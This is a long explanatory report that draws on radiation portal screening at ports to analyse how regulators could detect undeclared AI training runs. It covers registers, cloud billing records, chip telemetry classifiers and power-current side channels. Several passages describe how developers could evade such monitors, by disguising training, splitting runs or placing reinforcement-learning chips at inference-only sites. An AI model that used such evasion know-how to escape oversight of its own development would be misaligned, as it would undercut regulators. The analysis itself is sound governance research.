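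For a lawful radioactive shipment, the officer already knows that the material could be dangerous. The documents must show that the sender and recipient are allowed to have it, which no measurement of the cargo can confirm. An officer who only reads the licence could accept a forgery, so the reliable check is to ask the authority that issued it. GAO's *Border Security* (2006) tested this stage as well as the portals. Its investigators took radioactive sources across the US border at selected locations and observed how inspectors responded when the portals detected them, and they succeeded in getting the sources into the country.

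### Why a training detector needs a register

All three causes of false alarms have counterparts in the detection of AI training. A noisy power reading might briefly resemble training, and the monitor can measure again. Look-alikes are other workloads with a similar signature, perhaps a scientific simulation in which thousands of chips also alternate between computing and exchanging data. Such a simulation will still resemble training when measured again, so the monitor needs a different kind of evidence, such as the cloud provider's records of the job. The monitor can use those records, like a cargo manifest, to determine what pattern to expect.

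Lawful training runs, meaning those that are declared or permitted, may be a much larger part of the problem than licensed isotopes are at ports. A declared run and an undeclared one can be physically identical, so even a detector that never raised an alarm for a simulation would raise one for every lawful run, and the monitor would have to look each one up in a register. Each entry would need to identify at least the developer, the chips or site, the dates and the expected number of operations.

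Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 lawful runs and one unauthorised run take place in a year, and that a flawless detector finds all 201. Without a register, one alarm in 201 is real. A register containing 98% of the lawful runs would clear 196 of them and leave five alarms, one of which is real. The four false alarms come from lawful runs missing from the register, so better record-keeping would reduce them but a more accurate detector would not. With 99.5% of lawful runs registered, one of every two alarms would be real.

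The register can also cause misses. If the monitor clears every alarm from a site with a declared run, it will miss a second, undeclared run there. To prevent this, the monitor has to check whether the declared run accounts for the whole signal, as the officials in Malaysia did. For example, a declared run on 10,000 chips would not account for signs of training on 15,000.

### A permitted run that grows past its declared size

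Suppose a developer has permission for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the 20,000 H100 chips of the earlier example. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run should take about 72 days. If the developer continues the run beyond that, its signature stays the same. The detector still correctly indicates training, and the register still lists that site and developer. Only an estimate of the total computation could reveal the violation.

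The estimate of a run's size is uncertain if the monitor knows the number of chips and the running time but not how efficiently the chips are working. The run would reach its permitted size on day 58 at 50% of peak speed, but on day 96 at 30%. A monitor who raises the alarm on day 58 will accuse some developers whose slower runs are still within the limit. Waiting until day 96 to be certain will let a run at 50% exceed the limit by about two-thirds. Setting the portal's alarm threshold involves the same trade-off. Checking the chip count and running time again doesn't help, because the monitor still doesn't know the chips' efficiency.

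The overrun may also have an innocent explanation. Hardware failures can force a developer to repeat work, which adds operations without producing a larger model, and the rule would have to specify whether the repeated operations count. The EU's AI Act also allows two weeks for notification. In the example, two more weeks of training at 40% of peak speed would take a run from 10^25 to nearly 2 × 10^25 operations. If the developer had not foreseen crossing the threshold, a run that triggered an alarm during those two weeks would be large and unregistered but lawful.

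### Fine-tuning at a site declared for inference only

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a particular task by training it further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Suppose a company declares that a data centre runs only finished models, then uses 256 of its H100s for two days to fine-tune one. The chips adjust the model's parameters just as they would in a larger run, so a detector that reports training there is correct.

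Whether the company has broken a rule depends on what it had to declare. If its declaration committed it to doing no training at the site, even a job this small is a violation. If the law covers only runs above 10^25 FLOP, the job is less than a five-hundredth of the threshold and the alarm is a nuisance alarm.

A regulator could avoid many such alarms by letting inference sites do a stated amount of training. The monitor would then have to estimate the size of each job, with the uncertainty just described, and decide whether several small jobs were parts of one large run. Monitoring could also miss part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, some chips generate the attempts while others update the parameters. A company could put the first group in a data centre declared for inference. Those chips would do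 only inference, so a detector could correctly report no training there and still miss their contribution to the run.

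## How far better measurement can separate threats from harmless cargo

A threshold on the total count cannot separate a smuggled source from harmless goods that are more radioactive, such as the tiles in the earlier example. Overlap between the readings of threats and harmless items limits how well any detector can tell them apart. A reading that is equally common in both groups has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds that the cargo is a threat, however good the software is. To separate them better, a port has to measure a property that differs more between the two groups. For radiation, the obvious candidate is the energy of each gamma ray.

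### Energy windows

Portals already record gamma-ray energy, though crudely. Some models sort gamma rays into 256 channels, which the software merges into broad bands called energy windows, usually between two and eight. The table shows the typical share of each material's gamma rays that falls in each of three windows. Dalal and Han compiled these values from published measurements and the advice of PNNL scientists.

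| Material | Low energy | Middle | High energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highly enriched uranium | 95.4% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Weapons-grade plutonium | 93.4% | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| Fertiliser | 63.5% | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| Tiles | 65.8% | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Cat litter | 63.1% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Road salt | 66.2% | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Background only | 65.1% | 24.9% | 10.0% |

More than 90% of the gamma rays from each weapons material fall in the lowest window, compared with about 65% for each of the harmless goods, whose radiation comes mainly from natural potassium-40. A strongly radioactive load of tiles and a weakly radioactive piece of uranium might produce the same total count, but the share in the lowest window would be very different.

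### The classifier, step by step

Suppose that one unit of a material, right next to the detector, produces an average of λᵢ counts in window i. In a real passage, Dalal and Han assume that the count in that window follows a Poisson distribution with the average

g × λᵢ

The factor g covers everything else that affects the signal: the amount of material, its distance from the panels, its angle to them, the weather, and whatever the truck blocks. Nobody can model g well, because much of this is unknown. But g multiplies every window by the same amount, so it cancels out when each average is divided by the average total:

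qᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

These shares make up the material's energy spectrum. For a given total count, the split between the windows follows a multinomial distribution, as if each gamma ray fell independently into window i with probability qᵢ. This split does not depend on the material's distance or quantity. A recording of naturally radioactive cargo passing through a two-window portal supports this assumption. The counts rose and fell as the truck moved, but the ratio between the windows stayed roughly constant for about 23 seconds. The software can therefore add up the counts from the whole passage instead of using only the highest reading.

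However, the rule ignores the strength of the signal, so it treats two materials with the same spectrum alike even if one is a thousand times more radioactive. Dalal and Han cite earlier work that recommends also keeping a threshold on the total count, set at a fairly insensitive level.

If the portal records r₁ gamma rays in the first window, r₂ in the second and so on, the probability of that split for a given material is proportional to q₁ to the power r₁, times q₂ to the power r₂, and so on. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the material's prior probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

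score = r₁ log q₁ + r₂ log q₂ + … + log (prior probability)

The software computes this score for every material on its list and reports the material with the highest score. If some mistakes are worse than others, it instead applies the expected-loss rule described earlier.

A small example needs only two windows, so merge the middle and high ones. Uranium then divides 95.4% to 4.6%, and tiles 65.8% to 34.2%. Suppose the portal registers 20 gamma rays from a load, 19 low and one high. The likelihood ratio for uranium against tiles is

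(0.954 / 0.658)¹⁹ × (0.046 / 0.342) ≈ 156

If the prior odds were a billion to one against uranium, the updated odds are still about 6.4 million to one against. If the portal instead registers 100 gamma rays in the same proportion, 95 low and five high, the likelihood ratio rises to 156 to the fifth power, or about 93 billion, and the odds become 93 to one in favour of uranium.

### Why errors vanish as counts grow

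The speed at which this evidence builds up depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two spectra. This is the average amount that one gamma ray adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

divergence = q₁ log (q₁ / q′₁) + q₂ log (q₂ / q′₂) + …

Here q stands for the shares for the material actually in the container, and q′ for the shares for the alternative. The divergence is zero if the two spectra are identical and positive otherwise. For uranium against tiles it is 0.26 in natural logarithms, so overcoming prior odds of a billion to one takes about 79 gamma rays on average.

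Dalal and Han prove that if every spectrum on the list is different, the probability assigned to the true material approaches 1 as the expected count grows without limit. After n gamma rays, the evidence for the true material averages n times the divergence. Random variation grows only with the square root of n, and the prior stays fixed, so the evidence eventually outweighs both. The result holds for any number of materials.

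The theorem suggests three ways for a port to reduce errors. The cheapest is to add up the readings from a truck's whole passage, because the portal already collects them. The port could also slow the trucks to get more counts, or use finer energy windows to increase the divergence, but both cost money.

### Results on simulated cargo

Dalal and Han tested the classifier on simulated passages with total counts similar to real ones. The list contained the seven entries in the table and an equal mixture of uranium and plutonium. Each man-made material had a prior probability of one in a billion. In 10,000 simulated passages, the classifier never labelled a threat as harmless cargo or the reverse. It labelled 6.3% of tile loads as background and 11.1% of background readings as tiles, which would not matter at a port because officers would release both. Making all the priors equal did not change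 any decision between threat and harmless.

A method that makes no errors in 10,000 trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. If 400,000 to 800,000 containers a year carry enough NORM to set off a portal, that rate would mean 120 to 240 false alarms a year. This would be a very good result for a port, but in the earlier example, the whole country would need to have fewer than one false alarm a year for half the alarms to be real.

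A harder trial tested the case where smugglers hide between half a gram and 12 grams of uranium or plutonium in harmless goods. It had 29 classes: 24 such mixtures, four harmless goods and the background. All except the background produced the same average count in the lowest window, which made the total count nearly useless. The classifier still mislabelled each mixture less than 0.5% of the time. Its only false alarms came from road salt, at a rate of 1.1%. Ten well-chosen spectra worked about as well as all 29.

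The largest trial used 50 randomly generated sets of 100 classes, each with 75 threats and 25 harmless blends. On average, the classifier missed 0.1% of the threats and raised a false alarm for 0.8% of the harmless blends. The median false-alarm rate was zero, so a few blends that closely resembled a threat must have caused nearly all the errors. At a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, US ports would have 3,200 to 6,400 false alarms a year from NORM, compared with roughly 300,000 to 520,000 alarms a year before 2014.

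One uranium mixture in the 29-class trial has almost the same gamma-ray distribution as road salt. By calculation from the published values, the windows receive 66.4%, 26.6% and 7.0% of the mixture's gamma rays, compared with 66.2%, 27.3% and 6.5% for road salt. The divergence is about 0.0003 per gamma ray, some 800 times smaller than for uranium and tiles. A simulated passage produces about 50,000 gamma rays, so the expected miss rate for this mixture is still only about 0.2% if the priors are equal. The miss rate in the simulation was 0.3%.

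With a prior of one in a billion for the mixture and one in five for road salt, however, the same calculation classifies about 70% of these containers as salt. The prior decides the outcome here, although it made no difference when the spectra were far apart. An operator could offset the mixture's low prior by treating a missed threat as about a billion times worse than a needless inspection, which is not absurd for a nuclear weapon, but the port would then have to accept the false alarms from road salt.

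### Where more counts stop helping

The theorem applies to unlimited counts, but a truck spends about 20 seconds in front of the panels. At a prior of one in a billion, cutting the miss rate for that mixture from 70% to 1% would require roughly two and a half times as many gamma rays, or about 50 seconds per truck.

Steel and lead shielding absorbs low-energy gamma rays more strongly than high-energy ones, so it most weakens the low window, where uranium and plutonium stand out. A shielded source therefore produces fewer counts and has a different spectrum from the one on the list. The model accounts only for the lower counts, because it includes shielding in the factor g, which weakens every window equally.

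Dalal and Han's second theorem covers materials that are not on the list. As counts grow, the classifier converges on the listed material with the smallest divergence from the true spectrum. They present this as robustness, which is fair if a slightly unusual batch of fertiliser is labelled as fertiliser. But if shielding made a source's spectrum most similar to that of tiles, a longer scan would only increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Dalal and Han suggest adding a test for containers that fit none of the listed materials, and say that its value needs further study. Such a test would also stop any harmless blend missing from the list.

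The software can learn the spectra of tiles and fertiliser from past containers whose contents officers have confirmed. With millions of containers, the starting assumptions soon stop mattering, but Dalal and Han make an exception for very rare classes, and threats are the rarest of all. Ports have almost no confirmed shipments of smuggled uranium, so its spectrum has to come from laboratory measurements, combined with assumptions about packaging and cargo.

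If two spectra are identical, as with licensed and stolen caesium, the divergence is zero and no amount of counting helps.

### The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal

In 2005 the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, then the part of DHS responsible for developing radiation detectors, began work with CBP on the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal (ASP). The ASP used sodium iodide, which measures gamma-ray energies more precisely than plastic does. It was meant to identify the source of the radiation while the truck drove through, so that a load of tiles would not need a secondary inspection. The office planned to replace many of CBP's portals and handheld detectors, at a cost of $2 billion to $3 billion.

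Vendors claimed that the ASP would reduce false alarms by 80%, according to Physics Today's *DHS changes tack on radiation detection* (2011). DHS required the ASP to send at least 80% fewer trucks carrying only natural radioactive material to secondary inspection than the old portal did. The ASP also had to be at least as good at detecting unmasked nuclear material and medical or industrial sources, and better at detecting nuclear material masked by natural radiation. Congress had already barred full-scale purchases until DHS certified a significant improvement.

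CBP tested the ASP at Detroit, Laredo, Long Beach and New York, and GAO reviewed the results in 2013. In the first test, early in 2009, the ASP sent more trucks to secondary inspection than the old portals did, and CBP stopped the test after about two weeks. Engineers responded by raising the alarm thresholds in the software. In the second test that summer, referrals were about 70% lower than with the old portals, which was close to the target.

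However, most of the remaining alarms wrongly indicated nuclear weapons material. An alarm from an old portal indicates only that a truck is radioactive, and an officer with a handheld detector can often resolve it quickly. When an alarm indicates weapons material, officers must take extra security precautions and search the cargo thoroughly before they release it. CBP found these false alarms very disruptive, and GAO added that officers might start to doubt future ones. During the same test, an ASP stopped scanning without alerting the officer. If the old portals had not been running alongside it, CBP would have let cargo through unscreened.

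In February 2010, DHS gave up on using the ASP for first scans and kept it only as a candidate for secondary inspection, at a much lower cost of about $350 million. It failed in that role too, missing six of the ten criteria in the third test, in late 2010. It sometimes would not start in the morning or run for a full day, and direct sunlight interfered with it. It also raised so many alarms for nuclear material supposedly masked by natural radiation that trucks backed up and CBP had to suspend testing at times. DHS cancelled the programme in October 2011.

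GAO was not satisfied with the reasoning behind the cancellation either. Officials said the ASP needed trucks to average two miles an hour in secondary inspection and that ports could not enforce it, but they could not produce any analysis to support this. The detection office's acting director later testified that state weigh stations could hold trucks to that speed.

The National Research Council examined the performance tests that preceded these field trials. In those tests, the ASP was better than the existing equipment at finding moderately shielded uranium, but worse at correctly handling nuclear material masked by harmless radiation. Each unit would cost about $1.2 million over ten years, compared with $600,000 for an old portal. Savings from smoother operation would not cover the difference, so the case for buying it depended on better detection.

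That improvement was hard to judge because the detection office averaged all the test runs for a given source, whatever the thickness of the shielding. The council illustrated the flaw with made-up data, in which a new detector always identifies a source behind up to 12 cm of iron, succeeds less often behind 16 or 20 cm, and always fails at 24 cm. Its average score is 65% because the testers did more runs at the thicker settings; giving each thickness equal weight would raise it to 71%. Neither average is much help in predicting how the detector would perform against a real smuggler, who would choose one thickness. The council preferred a statement such as "the new detector performs as well as the old one behind 8 cm more iron".

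The council also found that much of the ASP's advantage might be available without buying it. At the council's suggestion, the detection office had Sandia National Laboratories reanalyse readings from CBP's existing handheld detectors with better software. The results improved dramatically and in some cases appeared better than the ASP's, though most of those differences were within the margin of error. A handheld detector cost about $27,000 over ten years, but officers had to find the right spot on the container and could not always reach it.

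Sandia also ran the software on nearly 1,200 readings collected in 2005 from ordinary traffic at a port. The software classified a small number of the usable readings as weapons material with high confidence. Nobody could check these results, because CBP and the detection office had not matched the readings to the shipping documents. They were far more likely to be false alarms than real detections, because weapons material is so rare in cargo.

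### New settings for the old portals

The plastic portals could also have been put to better use. In May 2009 GAO recommended that DHS consider making more use of energy windows in the existing equipment before deciding on the ASP. CBP began doing something similar in April 2014, with settings developed by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Until then, most portals had used the same general settings, which relied mainly on the total count. The laboratory analysed each portal's characteristics and cargo, and gave CBP a choice of settings that relied more on energy. Its staff then installed the chosen settings during annual calibration.

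By January 2016 the change had reached the 26 largest seaports and 16 important land crossings. Alarms at the seaports fell by 78%, almost the reduction that the ASP had failed to achieve. The laboratory estimated that this saved more than 57,000 hours of processing a year, or about 15 minutes for each alarm avoided. CBP could move 88 officers to other work, which was worth over $10 million a year, and expected to save another $55 million over ten years because it would need fewer portals for secondary inspection.

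The laboratory says the portals now detect threats better, but it published no detection probabilities to support this. Independent figures would be useful, since the laboratory designed the settings and calibrates the portals. If detection stayed the same, a 78% reduction in alarms would raise the precision in the earlier example from one real alarm in 231,000 to one in about 51,000.

CBP wanted officers to supervise the lanes from a central office and do other work between alarms. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) reported that some of the busiest ports still had too many alarms for this, even after the reduction. DHS planned to buy 150 to 250 enhanced portals for these ports. Its analysis suggested that the enhanced portals could have up to 99% fewer nuisance alarms than the original equipment.

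GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), however, reports that CBP officials said the new portals had produced more nuisance alarms in tests than the old ones. The agreed limit on nuisance alarms had by then been relaxed to almost twice the existing fleet's rate, which CBP expected to add 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning per portal per day. CBP officials partly blamed a requirement to detect threats they considered improbable. The DHS office running the purchase disagreed that its detection requirements had caused the delays, and pointed out that CBP had approved them. If CBP was right about the alarms, the cause was again the overlap between threats and harmless cargo, because each unusual threat added to the list adds readings that some harmless cargo may resemble.

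Meanwhile, CBP had added machine-learning software to at least 60 of its existing seaport portals. Officials told GAO that nuisance alarms had fallen tenfold at one port, but they gave no detection rate. The gain again came from better analysis of readings that the old portals could already take. HSToday's *DHS CWMD Suspends Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement and Replacement (RAPTER) Program* reports that DHS has also suspended a later programme to develop a modular portal.

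### A recent algorithm for moving detectors

Newer algorithms compare the whole spectrum with a model of the background instead of using a few windows. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed for detectors that move through a city, where the background keeps changing. The algorithm models the background as a blend of a few typical spectra, usually three. For each new reading, it checks how much adding a particular isotope's spectrum improves the fit, and raises an alarm if the improvement passes a threshold. Every ten minutes it relearns the background from the last hour of readings that did not cause an alarm.

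When the software relearns the background, it may include a source too weak to set off the alarm, making similar sources harder to detect later. To reduce this risk, it also leaves out readings from just before and after each alarm. Natural radioactivity is also a problem because its spectrum closely resembles the background. Jones and colleagues added a penalty that makes the software attribute ambiguous signals to the background. This reduced both false alarms from natural materials and the ability to detect those materials, which they considered acceptable in a search for threats.

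They report that the method detects sources at least as well as earlier versions that could not adapt. They give one false alarm per eight hours as an example of an acceptable rate in this kind of search. That may suit a team in a vehicle, who can stop and investigate. At a port lane with a new truck every 20 seconds, 1,440 trucks pass in eight hours, so the same rate would be about seven times the IAEA's suggested limit of one random alarm per 10,000 passages.

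## Recognising training from chip readings and cloud provider records

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates monitoring through cloud providers' billing and usage records as deployable today, but notes that existing rules still rely on figures developers report about their own runs. An outsider would find the providers' records hard to replace. The most distinctive traffic in a training cluster is the exchange of results between chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that this traffic stays on the internal network, where nobody outside the data centre can see it.

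### Estimating the size and type of a job

Heim and colleagues want providers to establish how many operations a large job performed and what kind of work it was. The number of operations is easier to establish, because a provider can multiply the chip-hours on the customer's bill by the chips' speed.

A customer who rents 8,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most 4.1 × 10^25 operations on them, because each chip peaks at about 10^15 operations a second. The customer therefore cannot have completed a 10^26 run on those chips. A 10^25 run is harder to rule out. At 40% of peak speed the chips would perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and the total would stay below 10^25 only if they averaged less than 24%. To find out whether the total reached 10^25, the provider would need to measure how hard the chips worked, for example by recording the activity of their processor cores or their power draw.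 Even a measured total is only an upper limit on the size of any one run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs.

The peak speed also depends on the number format, which a bill does not show. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, had a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s solve large systems of equations. The cluster performed 3.4 × 10^16 operations a second with high-precision numbers, and ten times as many in a test that allowed low-precision ones. In the example above, an 8-bit format would roughly double the upper limit to 8.3 × 10^25, still below 10^26.

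Heim and colleagues also start with scale when identifying the type of work. Few customers rent tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network, so a provider can ignore nearly all the jobs on its machines. Among the remaining jobs, a frontier training run should keep its chips at a fairly constant level of activity, exchange data between servers in regular patterns, and have little contact with the internet, whereas a chatbot service receives questions and sends answers all day. The provider would record examples of each kind of job on its own hardware and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then compare the results with what customers declare and follow up on any mismatch.

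When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence for such classifiers came from a public dataset of about 3,000 jobs, on which researchers could distinguish ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would hold in a working data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

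### Three thresholds and a running total

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turned these ideas into an explicit screening rule. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers could host a frontier run, that each provider knows who its customers are, and that providers share information about large jobs with each other or a central body. Because a developer might keep each job below the legal threshold, the rule also has to cover jobs too small to matter on their own.

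The provider first sorts individual jobs by comparing the total number of operations, the speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers with a threshold for each. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as "training", as does any job that the customer declares to be training. A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training", and a job that exceeds none is "non-training". For total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the revoked US order, because several jobs may be parts of one run. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days.

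In the second step, the provider takes all of each customer's jobs that could be training. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, then of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and then of both groups together. It lists the customer for inspection if a combined total reaches the legal threshold, such as 10^26 operations, or if the combined speed is too high. Seferis and Fist would set this speed limit so low that anyone who stayed under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time the field would have advanced.

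For a run of 10^26 operations, that limit corresponds to between 2,000 and 2,600 H100s in constant use. Exceeding it is enough for an inspection, so a customer who used 3,000 H100s for a single day would go on the list after performing about a thousandth of 10^26 operations. A company that only ran a chatbot on 3,000 chips would also go on the list if the provider calculated its speed from the number of chips rented. The running total adds very little, because a customer who stayed below the speed limit would take at least three years to reach 10^26. In effect, the rule lists everyone who rents more than a few thousand advanced chips at once.

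Many of those customers would be training something lawful. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs, including small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A series of unrelated experiments could look like one long run split into instalments.

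Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms to miss fewer real runs. They expect an unnecessary inspection to be a small burden because so few companies can afford frontier training, though that depends on what an inspection involves. They defend the rule by considering how a developer might try to evade it. They did not test it on any provider's records, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

The rule could still be very useful as a first filter. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 rent thousands of chips and one is carrying out an unauthorised frontier run. Looking only at the 100 large customers raises the base rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before anyone examines a chip reading. The filter loses almost no real cases, because a frontier run needs thousands of chips. However, 99 of the large customers are doing lawful work, and the monitor needs some other measurement to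 distinguish them from the one that is not.

### Nine readings from each chip

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether the chips' routine telemetry could do this. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without any noticeable loss of speed:

- how busy the processor is, and how busy the memory is
- how much memory is in use
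- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the rates at which data enters and leaves the chip

They took each reading once a second. None of them reveals the customer's code, data or model.

Training should look different from inference because it needs about three times as many operations for the same amount of text. Both run the text through the model, but training also calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as running the text through.

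However, a single snapshot of the chip is not enough to tell training from harmless jobs. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of harmless job on an H100 and measured how much each one computed for every byte it fetched from memory. For 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio fell within the range for training. Language models reading a user's prompt came especially close. A threshold on one quantity cannot rule out these jobs, so they cause false alarms, as tiles and fertiliser do in cargo screening.

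Rahman and Tajdari's classifier therefore uses changes in the readings over time. They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power draw, how much it varied, and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not.

The test data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. In 867 of the runs the chips were training models, and Rahman and Tajdari had disguised the training in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on four-fifths of the runs at a time and tested it on the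 remaining fifth.

It labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. Its detection probability, which Rahman and Tajdari call recall, was 98.9%, its false-alarm rate was 3.06% per window, and its precision was 97.4%. When they left out one chip model and trained the classifier on the other eight, it was more than 99% accurate on the missing one. However, a classifier trained on a single consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. Disguising the training can reduce detection to 43%, for the hardest method when the classifier had not seen it before.

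For undisguised jobs, Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on new runs, so there were no false alarms. The harmless jobs were the same in both tests, so the 3.06% false alarm rate probably arises only when the classifier must also learn to recognise disguised training. Some disguised training resembles inference, and a classifier that has learned to catch it will also mislabel some real inference. Ports face the same problem when they add unusual threats to the list a radiation portal must detect.

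The 100% figure also applies only to familiar kinds of work. The classifier's average accuracy was 97.6% on jobs it had never seen before, and a cloud provider's customers would constantly run new ones.

### What the 97% precision depends on

By Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio of 98.9 to 3.06, or about 32, makes 97% of alarms real only if about 54% of the windows are training. That matches the design of the experiment, in which 62% of the runs were training. The table shows how the same classifier would perform on other mixes of windows, per 100,000 windows.

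| Share of windows that are training | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 54% (the test set) | 53,400 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,890 | 2,750 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 989 | 3,030 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 3,060 | 3% |

An even mix of training and inference is realistic inside a company that develops frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, cites reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and Epoch's figures imply it spent $2.7 billion on inference. By that measure, 60% of the computing was training. The true share is probably lower, because the $4.1 billion seems to cover all research computing, which can include inference such as generating synthetic data.

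The mix also depends on whether the monitor counts jobs or chip time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes two clusters on which pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, made up only 0.9% and 3.2% of jobs but, because those jobs were so large, 69.5% and 94% of chip time. On the Japanese cluster, Konishi and colleagues found that jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3% of the total but used 73.3% of chip time. If the classifier had the same error rates per job as it has per window, its precision on the first two clusters would be 23% and 52% when counting jobs, and about 99% or higher when counting chip time.

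A mix of 1 training window in 100 is more realistic for a large provider with many kinds of customer. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories. Suppose a provider has two million H100s, most running finished models, and a customer trains a model on 20,000 of them. During the run, 1 window in 100 is training. If the run takes five weeks and the regulator monitors the provider all year, the share over the year is about 1 in 1,000. The share could be even lower at a data centre that has declared it does only inference, because most such declarations are presumably true.

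All these figures count any training as a real detection. A regulator looking for unauthorised training has a harder task. If 1% of a provider's windows belonged to an unauthorised run, 30% to lawful training and 69% to other work, the classifier would raise 989 real alarms per 100,000 windows, along with 29,670 from lawful training and 2,110 from other work. Only 3% of the alarms would be real. If the regulator had a complete register and could set aside every chip in a declared run, it would eliminate over 90% of the false alarms, and 32% of the remaining alarms would be real.

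Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability for each window, so its user can choose the alarm threshold. They suggest that a regulator looking for hidden training would choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would choose a high one to avoid bothering customers. But when hidden training is rare, the regulator may need a high threshold too. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%, about a thirtieth of its present value, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be real.

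The data could not confirm a rate that low. They include thousands of harmless windows, but these came from only 537 runs, and windows from the same run probably resemble each other. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on those runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6% per run.

### Measuring the current from outside

When the company under inspection owns the chips, its own software collects the telemetry, so it could send the regulator false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a measurement that the regulator could make with its own equipment. They clamped a coil around the power cable of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded changes in the current ten million times a second.

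They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 510 were of training and 170 of inference, using 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 covered 25 tasks unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers and copying memory. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for language models absent from its training data. Here too, more than half of the recordings were of training, so labelling every recording as training would have been 55% accurate.

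Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the model's parameters. This step depends more on memory speed than on processor speed, so the current briefly dips. These dips are slow enough that the regulator would not need very fast equipment. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still about 95%.

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once and then generates its answer piece by piece. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings covered only the first stage. This makes the test demanding, because processing a prompt resembles training more than generating an answer does, but a working chatbot service also spends much of its time generating answers.

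Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, then tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip, but with a much smaller model and different measurement settings. The classifier that had learned only from ordinary jobs mislabelled 2.4% of the windows in which the model was lawfully reading prompts, while the one that had also learned from disguised training mislabelled all of them. A regulator could not have predicted these results from the classifiers alone, so neither the 97% nor the 3.06% can be assumed to hold at another site.

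Kimpson's own detector needs no examples of training. It learns what the declared work looks like, in this case reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle, and raises an alarm when the current does not match. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and wrote answers for less than half an hour. The detector raised no alarms while the chip was writing answers, but the true false alarm rate for that work could still be as high as six an hour.

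False alarms from this kind of detector depend heavily on how complete the declaration is. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the recordings that the detector learned from, it flagged every window of that work. In a rougher check, a detector that had learned from a single session's recordings flagged 29% of windows when the same chip did the same work on other days. An alarm also means only that the work is undeclared. The detector raised alarms almost constantly during ordinary non-AI calculations, because nobody had declared them.

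### From eight chips to thousands

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, all in one server, and Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used one chip. A frontier run uses thousands of networked servers, and several features of such a run could change the readings.

A single-chip test runs the whole model on one chip, but developers often divide a large model among many chips, each of which handles a few layers or part of a layer. A chip may then have to wait for others to finish, so two chips in the same run can show different patterns. But the regular exchange of data between servers could make training easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that they spread over several chips. They expect larger runs to remain distinctive because of this exchange, which is plausible, but they have not tested it.

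The test runs were also short. Rahman and Tajdari's averaged less than three minutes, and Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings lasted five seconds. A real run lasts weeks, stops for hardware failures and regularly saves its progress. Konishi and colleagues planned for jobs on 256 chips that would write several terabytes to storage every hour, and a three-minute recording would usually miss those writes.

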